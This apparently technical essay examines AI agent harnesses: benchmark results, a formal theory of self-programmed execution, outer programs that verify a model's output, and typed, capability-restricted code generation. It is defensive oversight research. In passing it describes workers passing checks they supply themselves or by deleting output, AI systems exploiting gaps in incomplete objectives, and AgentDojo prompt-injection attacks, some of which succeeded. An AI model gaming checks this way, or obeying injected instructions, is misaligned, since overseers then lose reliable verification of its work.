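With GPT-5.6-Luna, STITCH solved 80.5% of attempts on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, against 73.0% for mini-SWE-agent and 79.0% for OpenAI's Codex CLI. Each task had two attempts, so STITCH's lead over Codex CLI was three attempts out of 200. On 45 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, STITCH scored 72.2%, mini-SWE-agent 60.0% and Codex CLI 56.7%. A version of STITCH that picked primitives at random scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 63.5% on Terminal-Bench 2, so much of the gain depended on choosing suitable primitives.

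### The rule from one turn to the next

RLMs, workflows and STITCH all have a rule, written in advance, for what happens after the model's program finishes. Self-programmed execution (SPE), O'Connor's term, has no such rule. The harness runs the completion, and the run ends unless the completion itself builds the next prefix and makes the self-call that gives the model another turn.

To imitate ReAct, the model writes a program that reads a file, adds the contents to its own source text, and calls the model on the result. The program could also leave out most of the earlier text, start again from a blank prefix, or call the model three times and continue with the best reply. The harness still parses and runs the programs and helps with failed ones. O'Connor counts that machinery as orchestration policy only if it restricts what the model can make happen next.

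To make that condition precise, O'Connor defines an *agentic machine* as three things, X = (S, p, h):

- S is the set of states the system can be in when it is about to call the model.
- p gives the prompt that the model receives in each state.
- h takes a state and a completion and gives the next state. Its value is **1** if the system halts, and ↑ if it runs forever without reaching another model call.

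In symbols, with P for the set of possible prompts and C for the set of possible completions,

$$p: S \to P, \qquad h: S \times C \to S \cup \{\mathbf{1}, \uparrow\}.$$

The model is outside the machine and may produce completions in any way, including at random. The orchestration policy at state x is the function that maps each completion c to h(x, c).

The organiser's outer program is an agentic machine whose state is the current prefix and the number of attempts left. The prompt function returns the prefix. The function h runs the completion and checks the timetable, then either halts or moves to a state with a new prefix and one fewer attempt.

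The model controls what happens next, in O'Connor's sense, if it can move the machine into any state, or into an exact working copy of any state. An *embedding* makes "copy" precise. It is a function e from the states of a machine X′ = (S′, p′, h′) to the states of X. It never sends two states to the same place, it leaves **1** and ↑ as they are, and for every state x′ and completion c it satisfies

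$$p(e(x')) = p'(x'), \qquad h(e(x'), c) = e(h'(x', c)).$$

The first equation means the copy gives the model the same prompt as the original. The second means that if both receive the same completion, the copy moves to the copy of the original's next state. By induction, the two keep producing the same prompts as long as they receive the same completions, and if one halts, so does the other. The prompts therefore give the model no information about whether the original or the copy is running.

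Two more definitions complete the account:

- The pair (X, x) *completion-generates* X′ if there is an embedding of X′ into X such that, for every state y in the copy, some completion c gives h(x, c) = y. From x, a single completion can reach any state in the copy.
- A state x₀ is an *SPE state* of X if (X, x₀) completion-generates X itself.

The organiser's program has no SPE states, provided that the scheduling function can't call the model. If the model keeps returning a reply that never parses, such as a lone closing bracket, a state with five attempts left continues after the first four replies and halts after the fifth. Its copy has to do the same, so it must also have five attempts left. But every completion uses up an attempt, so at most four are left one step after any state. The model can't reset the counter, whichever scheduling method it chooses.

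### Three machines with two states

O'Connor's smallest examples have two states, 0 and 1. The completions are also 0 and 1, and the prompt is the current state. Arithmetic is modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0. A copy of a state must have the same prompt, so each state's only possible copy is itself. A state is therefore an SPE state exactly when one completion leads from it to 0 and the other leads to 1.

| Rule for state a and completion b | Next states from 0 | Next states from 1 | SPE states |
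|---|---|---|---|
| h(a, b) = a + b | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 | both |
| h(a, b) = ab | 0 only | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| h(a, b) = a | 0 only | 1 only | neither |

With addition, the completion 1 switches the state and 0 leaves it unchanged, so the model can always produce either state. In the last machine, h does not depend on the completion, so the model has no influence.

With multiplication, the model can lose its choice of next state. From state 1, it can answer 1 to stay there or 0 to move to state 0. Once in state 0 it stays there, because 0 times anything is 0. A run can therefore be in an SPE state at one turn and not at a later one, and a model with full control at one turn can give it up for all later turns.

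### Why running the completion is enough

The theorem concerns a machine that O'Connor calls the *agentic evaluator*. Its states are programs, each paused at a call to the model. Such a program has the form

$$\text{let } c = \text{lm } q \text{ in } K,$$

where q is the prompt and K is the continuation. The prompt function returns q. The function h puts the model's completion in place of c and runs K until the program reaches another model call, halts, or runs forever. If E is a program with no undefined variables, then ⌜E⌝ is its text, held as data, and `eval` runs it:

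$$\text{eval}(\ulcorner E \urcorner) \longrightarrow E.$$

The model may return the text of any such program as its completion.

**Theorem.** The state x\* = `let c = lm q in eval c` is an SPE state of the agentic evaluator.

*Proof.* Let β be any state of the evaluator. Since β is a program, its text ⌜β⌝ is a possible completion. If the model returns ⌜β⌝, then x\* continues as

$$\text{let } c = \ulcorner \beta \urcorner \text{ in eval } c \;\longrightarrow\; \text{eval}(\ulcorner \beta \urcorner) \;\longrightarrow\; \beta.$$

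The program β is already paused at a model call, so it is the next state, and h(x\*, ⌜β⌝) = β. Nothing in the argument depended on which state β was, so every state is one completion away from x\*. Let each state be its own copy. This is an embedding, because both equations then hold automatically, and every state in the copy is reachable from x\*. Hence x\* completion-generates the whole evaluator. ∎

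The proof works because the continuation runs whatever it receives. A chatbot program whose continuation only prints the completion, `let c = lm q in print c`, halts after every reply, and the model can't cause another turn. A model at x\* could choose that program as its successor. This would be the evaluator's equivalent of answering 0 in the multiplication machine.

### The same policy can have either author

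A further result in O'Connor's paper is that x\* completion-generates every computable agentic machine with the same kinds of prompts and completions. *Computable* means that ordinary programs can work out p and h. The proof puts the other machine inside a loop:

```
Loop(z) = let q = Prompt(z) in
          let c = lm q in
          case Step(z, c) of
            next(z') -> Loop(z')
            halt     -> stop
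```

Here z is data describing the machine's current state, `Prompt` computes p, and `Step` computes h. For a ReAct agent, z would be the record of earlier turns, and `Step` would carry out the chosen action and extend the record. A model at x\* can therefore set up a ReAct agent by returning the text of this loop. It could also set up the organiser's outer program, including its limit of five attempts.

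Before the first call, a person could in principle have added to the harness any policy the model can write, and the agent would then behave identically. O'Connor accepts this and says that SPE is distinctive in who is responsible for writing the policy.

The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect better performance. Its definitions refer only to the completions a model could return, so it holds equally for a model that produces random characters. A model that could write a good policy in one completion may never do so. Whether to leave the control flow to a model depends in practice on whether the model or a programmer writes the better policy for a given task, and at what cost.

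### The case for leaving control to the model

A person who designs a harness in advance has to choose one policy for many tasks. Kuang and colleagues calculate what this costs in a simplified model. Suppose a mechanism suits a fraction μ of tasks, where it raises the success rate by u on average, and lowers the rate by c on the rest. A fixed harness must either always include the mechanism or always leave it out. Compared with a perfect choice for each task, it loses

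$$\min(\mu u,\; (1-\mu)\,c).$$

If a mechanism adds 10 percentage points on 40% of tasks and subtracts 5 points on the others, using it everywhere gains 4 − 3 = 1 point. Using it only where it helps gains 4, so a fixed harness that always uses it ends up 3 points lower. These losses add up over several mechanisms, as long as the mechanisms don't affect one another. STITCH's lead over its random version suggests that models can make some of these choices well. The argument for choosing per task applies equally whether the model picks mechanisms from a library or writes new code.

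Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives a different reason, based on what goes wrong when one model plans and carries out a long job in a single context. The model may stop early, for instance after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to favor its own findings when asked to check them, and it gradually loses track of the original instructions, especially after the harness has summarized earlier turns. A script can go through all 50 items and assign the checking to agents that have not seen the first agent's reasoning. A person could write such a script too, but Anthropic claims that Claude can fit its script to one task, whereas a general script has to allow for every case. Anthropic reports that developers used workflows to rewrite Bun, a JavaScript runtime, from Zig to Rust, but gives no benchmark figures.

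The most direct experimental support comes from a study in which Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained a small Qwen model on short versions of six tasks, with several harnesses and without one, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In one task, the training inputs had at most 64,000 tokens and the test inputs up to 4 million. Without a harness, the model often did best on the short tasks, but little of the improvement transferred to the long ones. As an RLM, it learned more slowly, but its scores on the long tasks closely followed its scores on the short ones. They suggest this is because the code it learned to write still divided the long input into pieces of a familiar size. Training with CodeAct also transferred well when a short program could solve the whole problem, but the model did poorly when many pieces needed separate judgement.

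Those experiments support letting the model write the code within a turn, including calls to other models. They don't test SPE, because an RLM's main loop stays fixed. O'Connor argues for going further because people now work hard to design orchestration policies by hand, and learned methods have overtaken hand-designed ones before. When O'Connor ran the SPELL experiments, nobody had trained a model for the language, so it remains a prediction that the same will happen with orchestration.

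### The case for fixed or composed control

Each piece of control code the model writes adds a chance of error. If each of k newly written mechanisms fails independently with probability ε, the whole harness works with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. With six mechanisms and a 5% risk for each, that is about 74%. STITCH avoids the problem by using code that has already passed its tests. Kuang and colleagues limit the result to code that gets only one try. The organiser's outer program and SPELL both return errors to the model for correction, which makes the disadvantage smaller in practice.

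The STITCH paper claims that STITCH costs 638 times less than writing a harness from scratch. This figure compares the price of choosing primitives with the estimated price of generating as much text as a full harness contains, without running a system that writes one. Having a model write a 30-line workflow script on top of an existing harness would cost far less than that estimate.

In the RLM experiments, Qwen3-Coder made many more syntax errors than GPT-5 when writing control code, and the further RLMs its code started made errors too. Its OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2, while GPT-5's hardly changed. Code that runs without errors can still divide a problem badly. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-Mini, a set of long problems whose parts depend on one another. Working as an RLM raised its overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, mostly through gains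 in chess and logic, but its mathematics score dropped from 26.0% to 5.6% and its computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. When a person added hints about how to break the problems down, mathematics rose to 32.0%, computer science to 46.0%, and the overall score to 65.6%. The model could carry out a good decomposition in those two subjects but often didn't find one by itself.

Cost and time are harder to predict when the model decides how many calls to make. The median RLM run cost less than the median run of the model alone, but the average was higher because a few runs went on for a long time without finding an answer. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction of the method, also reports longer delays, with an execution time of 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. With Kimi K2, a query at depth 2 took as long as 545.5 seconds. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic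 workflows in Claude Code* recommends starting with a small task because workflows can use substantially more tokens than a normal session.

*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) proposes a system, λ-RLM, that divides long inputs as the RLM does but doesn't let the model write the control code. Instead, a fixed library of tested operations splits the text, applies a step to every piece, filters the results and combines them. The model only answers questions about the small pieces. Choosing how to split the input sets an upper limit on the number of calls before the system makes the first one. The organiser's pairs would suit this design because their number, 780, is known in advance. The search for a software bug would suit it less well, because what the agent finds in one file often determines which file it should read next.

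Hand-built harnesses also remain hard to beat. With GPT-5.6-Terra, a stronger model than the one in STITCH's main tests, Codex CLI succeeded in 88.0% of attempts on the SWE-bench sample and STITCH in 86.5%. SPELL roughly matched Codex CLI on one coding benchmark and did worse on two non-coding tests. This may be partly because models rarely use the freedom SPELL gives them. In O'Connor's benchmark runs, they mostly rebuilt the ordinary agent loop, with one self-call per turn, although they could write more unusual programs when a task required it. Codex CLI is also a mature harness that probably resembles the one OpenAI used in training GPT-5.4, whereas GPT-5.4 had to learn SPELL from its instructions during the test. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of letting the model write the control flow from the effect of working in an unfamiliar language.

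## What keeps the outer program responsible for the task

When a model writes its own control flow, that code determines which steps to take, how many calls to make and when to stop. The organiser still needs a timetable without clashes, so something has to check whether the final plan meets that requirement. An outer program can do this check itself, even if it leaves all the other work to an inner program.

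Human contracts often divide responsibility in the same way. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling what AI agents may access, borrows its idea of delegation from contract law, where one party transfers duties to another. Under the common law, a party who delegates a duty normally remains liable for it, so a builder who hires an electrician still owes the customer a house with working lights.

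Here, an outer program is responsible for a task if no result counts as the finished task until the outer program has accepted it. This requires four conditions:

- It keeps the specification where the inner program can't change it.
- It receives the result back.
- It can reject the result and do something else instead.
- It sets the inner program's budget and permissions.

### Taking the conditions away

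Suppose the organiser asks the model to write the checker as well as the scheduling function. If the model leaves out the rule that a speaker can't be in two places at once, it may do so in both programs. The checker would then pass the plan with talks 12 and 40 in the same slot, because it tests the plan against the model's incomplete version of the organiser's requirements.

The inner program may be able to change even a specification that a person wrote. The organiser's outer program passes the list `talks` to the scheduling function and then checks the plan against the same list. In Python, a function can change a list it receives, so if the scheduling function deleted the speaker from talk 40's record, the plan would pass the check with the clash still there. The organiser can prevent this by passing a copy. SPELL avoids the problem by running each self-call in a fresh environment, where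 the inner program can't overwrite the outer program's variables.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, call this kind of fault *self-attestation*. The check is strict, but the program under test supplies the value being checked. They audited their own software and found three cases. They also found 47 checks, in code that had already passed review, that succeed when the thing they should examine is missing. A worker could pass such a check by deleting its output. Their remedy is to give every worker a separate checker that it can't write to, and to ignore the worker's claim that it has finished.

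Without the second condition, the rules and the checker may be sound, but the checker has nothing to examine. If the outer program starts the inner program and exits, and the inner program publishes its timetable directly on the conference website, attendees will be the first to find any clash in it.

An outer program can also find a fault in the plan but have no fallback, so it logs a warning and publishes the timetable anyway. To reject the plan, it needs an alternative, such as trying again, using a simpler timetable that the organiser made by hand, or reporting the failure.

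*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scala system in which the programmer can write a fallback next to the model call. The call specifies the type of value to return, and the model writes code to produce it. If the retries run out before the model has written acceptable code, the call raises an exception, and the surrounding program can catch it and run the fallback. The same handler also catches failures from model calls nested inside the generated code, even unrelated ones. A second version of the call avoids this problem by returning the failure as an ordinary value. The type is only a small part of a specification, though, since a timetable with a clash has the same type as one without.

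The right response to a failed task depends on whether its effects can be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests that a system can reassign the task automatically if the effects are reversible, but should stop or call a person if they are irreversible and the task is critical. The organiser can throw away a draft timetable and ask for another, but can't take back emails that have told 40 speakers when to arrive.

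The budget matters because the other conditions depend on the inner program finishing. If the scheduling function tries all 40! arrangements, the outer program keeps waiting and never runs the checker. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe two agents in a research system that got stuck in a loop of clarification requests in late 2025. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. The system had no stop conditions, budget limits or live cost monitoring.

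Bhardwaj and colleagues found six places in their own work where they had declared a limit that no code enforced. Their system now applies the spending limit during each attempt as well as between attempts, and it holds back a reserve so that a run it cuts short can still leave a written handover. The organiser's program also needs to reserve time for the fallback, because the fifth attempt could otherwise use all that remains.

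Permissions matter because rejecting a plan doesn't undo what the inner program did while making it. If the scheduling function can send email, it can send out the timetable before the checker runs. SPELL groups functions with outside effects, such as writing files, into sets that the user can withhold. The organiser's function needs no such access, since it only has to return a plan.

### Contracts between programs

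Most of this comes from ordinary software engineering. In the 1980s, Bertrand Meyer developed *design by contract*, which requires the caller of a piece of code to establish its *preconditions* and the code to then deliver its *postconditions*. *Invariants* must stay true. For the scheduling function, a precondition is that every talk has at least one speaker, a postcondition is that the plan has no clashes, and an invariant is that the list of talks stays the same.

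According to *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), the method assumes that compiled code gives the same output for the same input. Once someone has verified such code, its callers can rely on it without checking again. A call to a model breaks this assumption because the model may write different functions from the same prefix.

In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that a model call's postcondition holds only where the surrounding program checks it. They examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a model. In 48% of these places, the model's output determined what the program did next or ran as code, and 73% of those outputs never reached a person.

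At 82% of the call sites, these programs checked both before and after the call. Yet 63% of the constraints that Weng and colleagues expected were not properly in place, and only 5.3% of the call sites met all of them. To decide which constraints to expect, they had one AI agent describe the purpose of each call and another derive the constraints from that description without seeing the code. Human reviewers checked each step. The 5.3% figure is a strict measure because one missing constraint counts as failure, but some of the gaps were dangerous. Weng and colleagues identified 60 ways the gaps might cause harm and got 38 of them to work on running software. Enforcing the missing constraint in code stopped all 38.

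They also grade constraints by how hard it is to break them. A constraint stated only in the prompt fails whenever the model ignores it, while one that the program checks fails only if the check has a bug. The strongest constraints remove the means of breaking them, for example by giving the inner program no access to the website. The organiser should therefore check whether each rule exists only as a comment in the prefix.

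Ye and Tan put the whole arrangement into one contract with seven parts:

$$C = (I, O, S, R, T, \Phi, \Psi)$$

For the timetable, I describes the talk records and O describes the form of the plan. S lists the tools the inner program may use, R sets its budget, and T sets its time limit. Φ contains the success criteria, and Ψ lists the events that end the contract regardless of success. An active contract can end only if the agent fulfils it, the agent breaks a limit, the time runs out, or someone cancels it.

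The success rule needs care. Each criterion φᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the criteria it meets add up to a threshold θ:

$$\sum_i w_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[\varphi_i] \ge \theta$$

Suppose the organiser gives a weight of 0.5 to placing every talk, 0.3 to avoiding clashes and 0.2 to short walks between rooms, with a threshold of 0.7. A plan that places every talk and keeps walks short scores 0.7 and passes, even if it has clashes. For rules that allow no exceptions, the threshold has to equal the sum of the weights, or the outer program has to check those rules separately.

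Tomašev and colleagues apply similar ideas to AI agents that hire one another, in a proposal that covers auctions, reputations and digital contracts. Under their principle of *contract-first decomposition*, an agent delegates a piece of work only if someone can verify the result precisely. Otherwise, it divides the work until an available check can verify each piece. They also hold that an agent remains accountable for all the work it accepts, including any it subcontracts. If A hires B and B hires C, A holds B liable for C's mistakes, and B seeks compensation from C.

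That last step has no equivalent in the scheduling example. The outer program can't claim compensation from a function, and a bad reputation has no effect on code that it runs once and discards. Ye and Tan make the same point about agents that exist for only one task, and conclude that limits have to be built into the system because sanctions can't work. The outer program therefore has to check the plan before accepting it.

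### Calls that return to a waiting program

A self-call can be the last thing the outer program does, or it can return a value to a program that has more to do:

```
# The self-call is the last act
return self_call(prefix)

# The value returns to a waiting program
plan = self_call(prefix)
if check(plan, talks) finds no faults:
    return plan
else:
    return fallback()
```

In the upper version, the outer program returns whatever the inner program returns. It may still have limited the inner program's time and permissions, but it can't reject the plan, so whoever started the outer program receives the plan unchecked. In the lower version, the continuation contains the check and the fallback, and every result passes through one of them before leaving the program.

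SPELL supports both forms, because its self-call returns a value like any other function. Models usually put the self-call last, since they mostly use it to give themselves another turn, but a final check is still possible. If a run lasts 100 turns and every turn but the last ends in a self-call, the value from turn 100 becomes the value of turn 99, then of turn 98, and so on back to the program that started the run. That program needs only one returning call to receive the result of the whole chain.

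SPELL's standard initial program contains only the task and a self-call, so it includes no checks. O'Connor notes that a user can replace it with one that also runs tests or calls a review agent. The organiser could put the 780 pair tests in the initial program and leave every later turn to the model.

### A final check leaves the control flow free

By O'Connor's definitions, a check in the initial program does not reduce the freedom that self-programmed execution gives the model. The following argument uses those definitions but is not O'Connor's.

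In an SPE state, a single completion can take the machine to a working copy of any of its states. Suppose the inner program is free to call the model, and let V be a checker that always finishes and never calls it. Given a plan, V returns either the plan or a failure message. Place it after `eval`:

$$x_V = \text{let } c = \text{lm } q \text{ in let } r = \text{eval } c \text{ in } V(r)$$

**Claim.** The state x_V is an SPE state of the agentic evaluator.

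*Proof.* Each state β of the evaluator is a program paused at a model call. Define its copy as the same program with the check waiting behind it:

$$e(\beta) = \text{let } r = \beta \text{ in } V(r)$$

- The copy gives the model the same prompt as β, because β has to finish before V can start.
- If a completion takes β to another state β′, the same completion takes the copy to `let r = β′ in V(r)`, which is e(β′).
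- If β runs forever without another model call, so does the copy.
- If β halts, V runs on its value and finishes without calling the model, so the copy halts too.

Different states have different copies, since V is the same in all of them. So e is an embedding. From x_V, the model can return the text ⌜β⌝, and the program continues as

$$\text{let } r = \text{eval}(\ulcorner \beta \urcorner) \text{ in } V(r) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{let } r = \beta \text{ in } V(r) = e(\beta).$$

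Every copy is therefore one completion away, and x_V is an SPE state. ∎

The proof works because O'Connor's definitions use one symbol, **1**, for every way of halting, so a run that returns a valid timetable counts as the same outcome as one that returns a failure message. The model can therefore have full control over the run without being able to declare the result acceptable.

In O'Connor's formal language, a program can't discard its continuation, but real languages are less strict. In Python, for example, a single command can end the whole process, including a checker waiting in it. A practical outer program should therefore run the inner one in a separate process.

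Retrying after a rejection changes the argument slightly. Let ok(r) be true when the checker accepts r, and let `retry` call the model again:

$$x_R = \text{let } c = \text{lm } q \text{ in let } r = \text{eval } c \text{ in if } ok(r) \text{ then } r \text{ else } \textit{retry}$$

The copies above no longer work. Where β would halt with a rejected value, its copy would make another model call. But suppose there is a value a that the checker accepts. The model can then return a program that runs β, ignores its value and returns a instead:

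$$e_a(\beta) = \text{let } r = (\text{let } s = \beta \text{ in } a) \text{ in if } ok(r) \text{ then } r \text{ else } \textit{retry}$$

This copy gives the same prompts, makes the same transitions and halts when β halts, so x_R is also an SPE state. (If the outer program also retries after crashes, the inner program has to catch its own errors.) For the organiser, a is any valid timetable. If no valid timetable exists and retries are unlimited, the model can't end the run, whatever control flow it writes.

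A hard limit on model calls restricts the model's control flow. Like the organiser's limit of five attempts, it leaves the machine with no SPE states. So an outer program can judge the result without restricting the control flow, but it can't cap the cost without doing so.

### If a successor loses the task statement

A model that controls its own prefix can delete the task from it. In SPELL, the user's request is a piece of text in the program, and the model can remove it or write a new prefix that leaves it out. A later call would then continue without the requirement that no speaker give two talks at once.

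SPELL can delete the user's request by accident. After certain errors, it shows the model the failed block of code for one turn and then deletes the block. In O'Connor's example, the block contains the user's request, "List the files.", as well as the faulty line. The model receives a recovery message with advice to copy out anything it will still need, and the request survives only if the model does so. O'Connor lists excessive pruning among the possible reasons why SPELL solved fewer tasks than Codex CLI.

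A waiting outer program limits the harm by checking the output against its own copy of the specification, which the model can't reach even if it loses or rewrites the copy in its prefix. A successor that has lost the rule about speakers will probably produce a bad timetable, and the outer program will reject it. The outer program can then build the next prefix from its own copy of the rules.

The loss wastes an attempt, but the outer program still won't accept a clash. But this protection covers only what the checker tests. If the organiser mentioned the keynote speaker's wheelchair only in the prompt, and a successor deletes that sentence, the plan may put the keynote in an upstairs room and still pass.

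### What the specification leaves out

Even a specification that survives intact may omit something the user cares about. The outer program will accept a timetable that meets all four conditions, even if it puts the two most popular talks in the same slot or schedules a speaker's only talk an hour before their flight lands. Tomašev and colleagues discuss the same weakness in delegation generally. A designer may give an AI system an incomplete objective, and the system may score well by exploiting what the objective leaves out.

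The four conditions make it easier to find and fix a missing rule, because the rules are in one place and the outer program can report which ones it tested. They can't supply the rule themselves. After a complaint about flights, the organiser adds arrival times to the talk records and a line to the checker, and every later plan has to pass the new check. If the rules existed only inside the model's code, the organiser would have to look for the mistake in a new program each time.

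Weng and colleagues' method also suggests a way to find omissions in advance. Reading a checker doesn't reveal which rules are missing, and people who read the code first tend to overlook the same rules. The organiser could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the checker to list what a good timetable needs, then compare that list with the checker's rules. For matters of taste, it may be better to show a person the draft before publishing it, while it is still easy to change.

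### Programs can't be held to account

Moral and legal responsibility stays with people and organisations, because a program can't owe a duty, pay compensation or regret a clash. The four conditions cover only where the decision to accept a result is made and whose rules govern it.

Work on AI agents generally makes the same separation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes *ownership*, which ties an agent to a responsible human, from *delegation*, which gives the agent only temporary rights. In its example, Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. She remains the accountable owner throughout, whether the permission expires or she withdraws it early. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) concludes from a legal case that companies may be liable for what their AI agents do. It proposes verifiable records of who authorised an agent and under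 what conditions. It also warns that courts may struggle to apply existing rules on agency to systems that learn or modify themselves.

How an outer program works still affects whether it is fair to hold a person responsible. Tomašev and colleagues warn against the *moral crumple zone*, Madeleine Clare Elish's term for an arrangement in which a human takes the blame for a system they could not meaningfully control. They also warn that people who receive too many approval requests start to approve them without looking.

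An organiser has real control over what the conference publishes if they wrote the rules, receive a list of failed tests and can fall back on another timetable. If the software instead shows them a finished grid of 40 talks and an "approve" button the night before the conference, they are formally responsible for the decision but unlikely to notice that talks 12 and 40 have the same speaker.

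## Checking the inner program before it runs

An outer program with its own rules can reject a bad timetable, but it can't recall emails that the scheduling function has already sent. Finding the fault before the inner program runs is safer, but there is a mathematical limit to how much anyone can learn from the program's text alone.

### What no checker can decide

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no procedure can correctly answer a question about behaviour for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Behaviour here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs. The theorem therefore applies to whether a scheduling function ever returns a plan with a clash, but not to whether a program's text contains the word `import`, which any text editor can check.

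The proof for clashes is short. Suppose a checker D could always tell whether a function ever returns a clash. Take any program M and write this function around it:

```
def schedule(talks):
    run M
    return a plan with talks 12 and 40 in slot 4
```

The function returns a clash if M finishes, and otherwise never returns. D's result for the function would therefore show whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can work that out for every M, so D can't exist.

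The same construction works for any other behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. If a program that never returns has the property, we can pick a program g that lacks it and build a function that runs M and then does what g does. This function lacks the property exactly when M finishes. If a program that never returns lacks the property, we can use the opposite property instead.

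A checker can still be right about many programs if it is allowed to reject the rest. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) states that no verifier can be both sound and complete. A *sound* verifier never passes a program that breaks its specification, and a *complete* one never fails a program that meets it. Most formal verifiers are sound but not complete, so a failed check doesn't prove that the program has a bug. This is a nuisance for a person who has to rewrite a correct program to satisfy the checker, but it matters less when a model wrote the program, because the outer program can have the model write another.

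One way round the theorem is to restrict the language. If the number of passes through each loop must be fixed before the loop starts, every program finishes, and M can no longer be an arbitrary program. Even then, some questions about all possible inputs stay undecidable, and the restrictions also rule out useful programs. Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, handles only part of Rust. When Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) collected programming problems for Verus in *VeriContest*, they had to leave out those that need fractional numbers or certain common data structures.

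A checker can also limit how many passes through a loop it examines. Kani, a tool from Amazon Web Services, copies out the body of each loop a fixed number of times, turns the result into one large logical formula, and uses a solver to check whether any input breaks an assertion. Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, apply it to Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers. The loop never needs more than 93 passes, so 94 copies cover every possible input, but the solver had not finished after an hour. When they replaced the copies with a general statement about the loop, the check took 0.54 seconds, but it proved only that the result is positive, because the solver couldn't complete the proof that the result divides both numbers.

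Otherwise, the outer program can accept only code that passes a cautious check, or it can demand a proof along with the code. Type checking is the most familiar cautious check. A *type* classifies values, for example as whole numbers or text, and a compiler for a typed language refuses code that might mix them up. It will reject this line, where `Int` means a whole number:

```
val rooms: Int = if talks.length >= 0 then 8 else "eight"
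```

The length of a list is never negative, so the line would always produce the number 8. Instead of working that out, the compiler requires both branches to be whole numbers, which it can check for every program.

### A typed hole for the model to fill

LACUNA, the Scala system whose fallback handlers came up earlier, applies this check to code that a model writes while the program is running. It adds one operation to the language:

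```
def agent[T](task: String): T
```

The programmer writes `agent` where the program needs a value, describes the task in plain language, and states the type T of the result. Programming tools call such a gap a *typed hole*, because the type of the missing piece is known even though its contents aren't. When the program reaches the hole, the following happens:

1. LACUNA sends the model the task, the type T, the source code around the hole, and a list of the variables available there with their types.
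2. The model returns Scala code, which can contain loops, tool calls, new functions and further calls to `agent`.
3. LACUNA puts that code into the hole in the surrounding source and runs the ordinary Scala compiler on the result.
4. If the code compiles, it runs, and its value takes the place of the call. If not, LACUNA adds the compiler's error messages to the prompt and asks the model again, up to a set number of times.

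The compiler rejects code that uses a name the surrounding program doesn't define, passes the wrong type of argument to a tool, or returns the wrong type. Tools don't need to be registered separately because each one is just a function visible at the hole.

Python's `eval` runs a string without first checking its names and types, so errors in them appear only when execution reaches them. A typed language is normally compiled before the program starts, and the information about names and types is no longer available when the program runs. Zhao and colleagues therefore extended the Scala compiler so that each call to `agent` carries the values of nearby variables and the text of the surrounding code. The model's code is then subject to the same rules as code typed there by a person.

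Their bank-balance example shows why it matters that the check comes first. A variable `balance` holds 100. The program asks for code that subtracts 50 and returns the new balance as a whole number, and the model writes:

```
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The last line produces the text "remaining: 50" where the program needs a number. A system that checked the result only after running the code would detect the mistake when the balance was already 50. If the model then retried with correct code, the balance would drop to 0. LACUNA's compiler rejects both lines before either runs, reporting that it found a `String` but required an `Int`. The balance is still 100, and a correct second attempt leaves it at 50.

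This all-or-nothing guarantee covers only errors the compiler can detect. Code that subtracts 50 and then divides by zero can compile, and it would crash after deducting the money.

### Permissions in the types

The types described so far restrict the form of the code and its result. LACUNA can also restrict which files, connections and data the code touches, through an experimental Scala feature called *capture checking*. It relies on *capabilities*, which are unforgeable values that a program must hold to use a resource. Code can send email only if it holds the value that stands for the mail connection. The variables visible at a hole therefore also determine what the model's code may do. If the organiser's program makes the travel records visible but not the mail connection, code that tries to send an email doesn't compile.

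Hiding a variable would not be enough by itself, because code could keep a capability for later. Suppose a hole lies inside a block that grants access to files, and the model returns a function that reads a file whenever someone calls it. The function would still have access after the block ended. Capture checking prevents this by recording in each function's type which capabilities it uses. In Scala's notation, `String -> String` is a function from text to text that uses none, and `String ->{io} String` is one that uses the capability `io`. The compiler rejects the code because `io` would outlive its block.

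The same bookkeeping can protect private data. Suppose some speakers have told the organiser about medical needs that affect where they can speak, and the model that writes the code runs on another company's servers. LACUNA can wrap these details in a container that lets code work on them only through functions that use no capabilities. Such a function can't print, write to a file or contact the hosted model, and its result comes back in the same kind of container. The hosted model can therefore write the function without receiving the medical details. If the work needs judgement about the details, the function can call a second model on the organiser's computer.

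Scala code can bypass all these checks by looking up parts of the program by name while it runs, or by starting another program outside Scala. Zhao and colleagues recommend a compiler setting that forbids both.

A test of the permissions used attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. Of 949 attacks, 7 succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1 with o4-mini. Two earlier defences, CaMeL and TACIT, each let through none with Gemini and one with o4-mini. Some attacks remain possible because the model needs certain capabilities for its task, and hidden instructions can cause it to misuse them. The compiler enforces the permissions a programmer grants but can't detect whether they are too broad.

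### What the check costs

On BrowseComp-Plus, the set of hard research questions, LACUNA answered 27.1% correctly with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The compiler rejected 8.6% of the code the model wrote. This led to an average of 0.7 retries per question, though two-thirds of the questions needed no retries. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the check doesn't reduce accuracy, but the experiment can't establish that because it didn't test LACUNA without the check.

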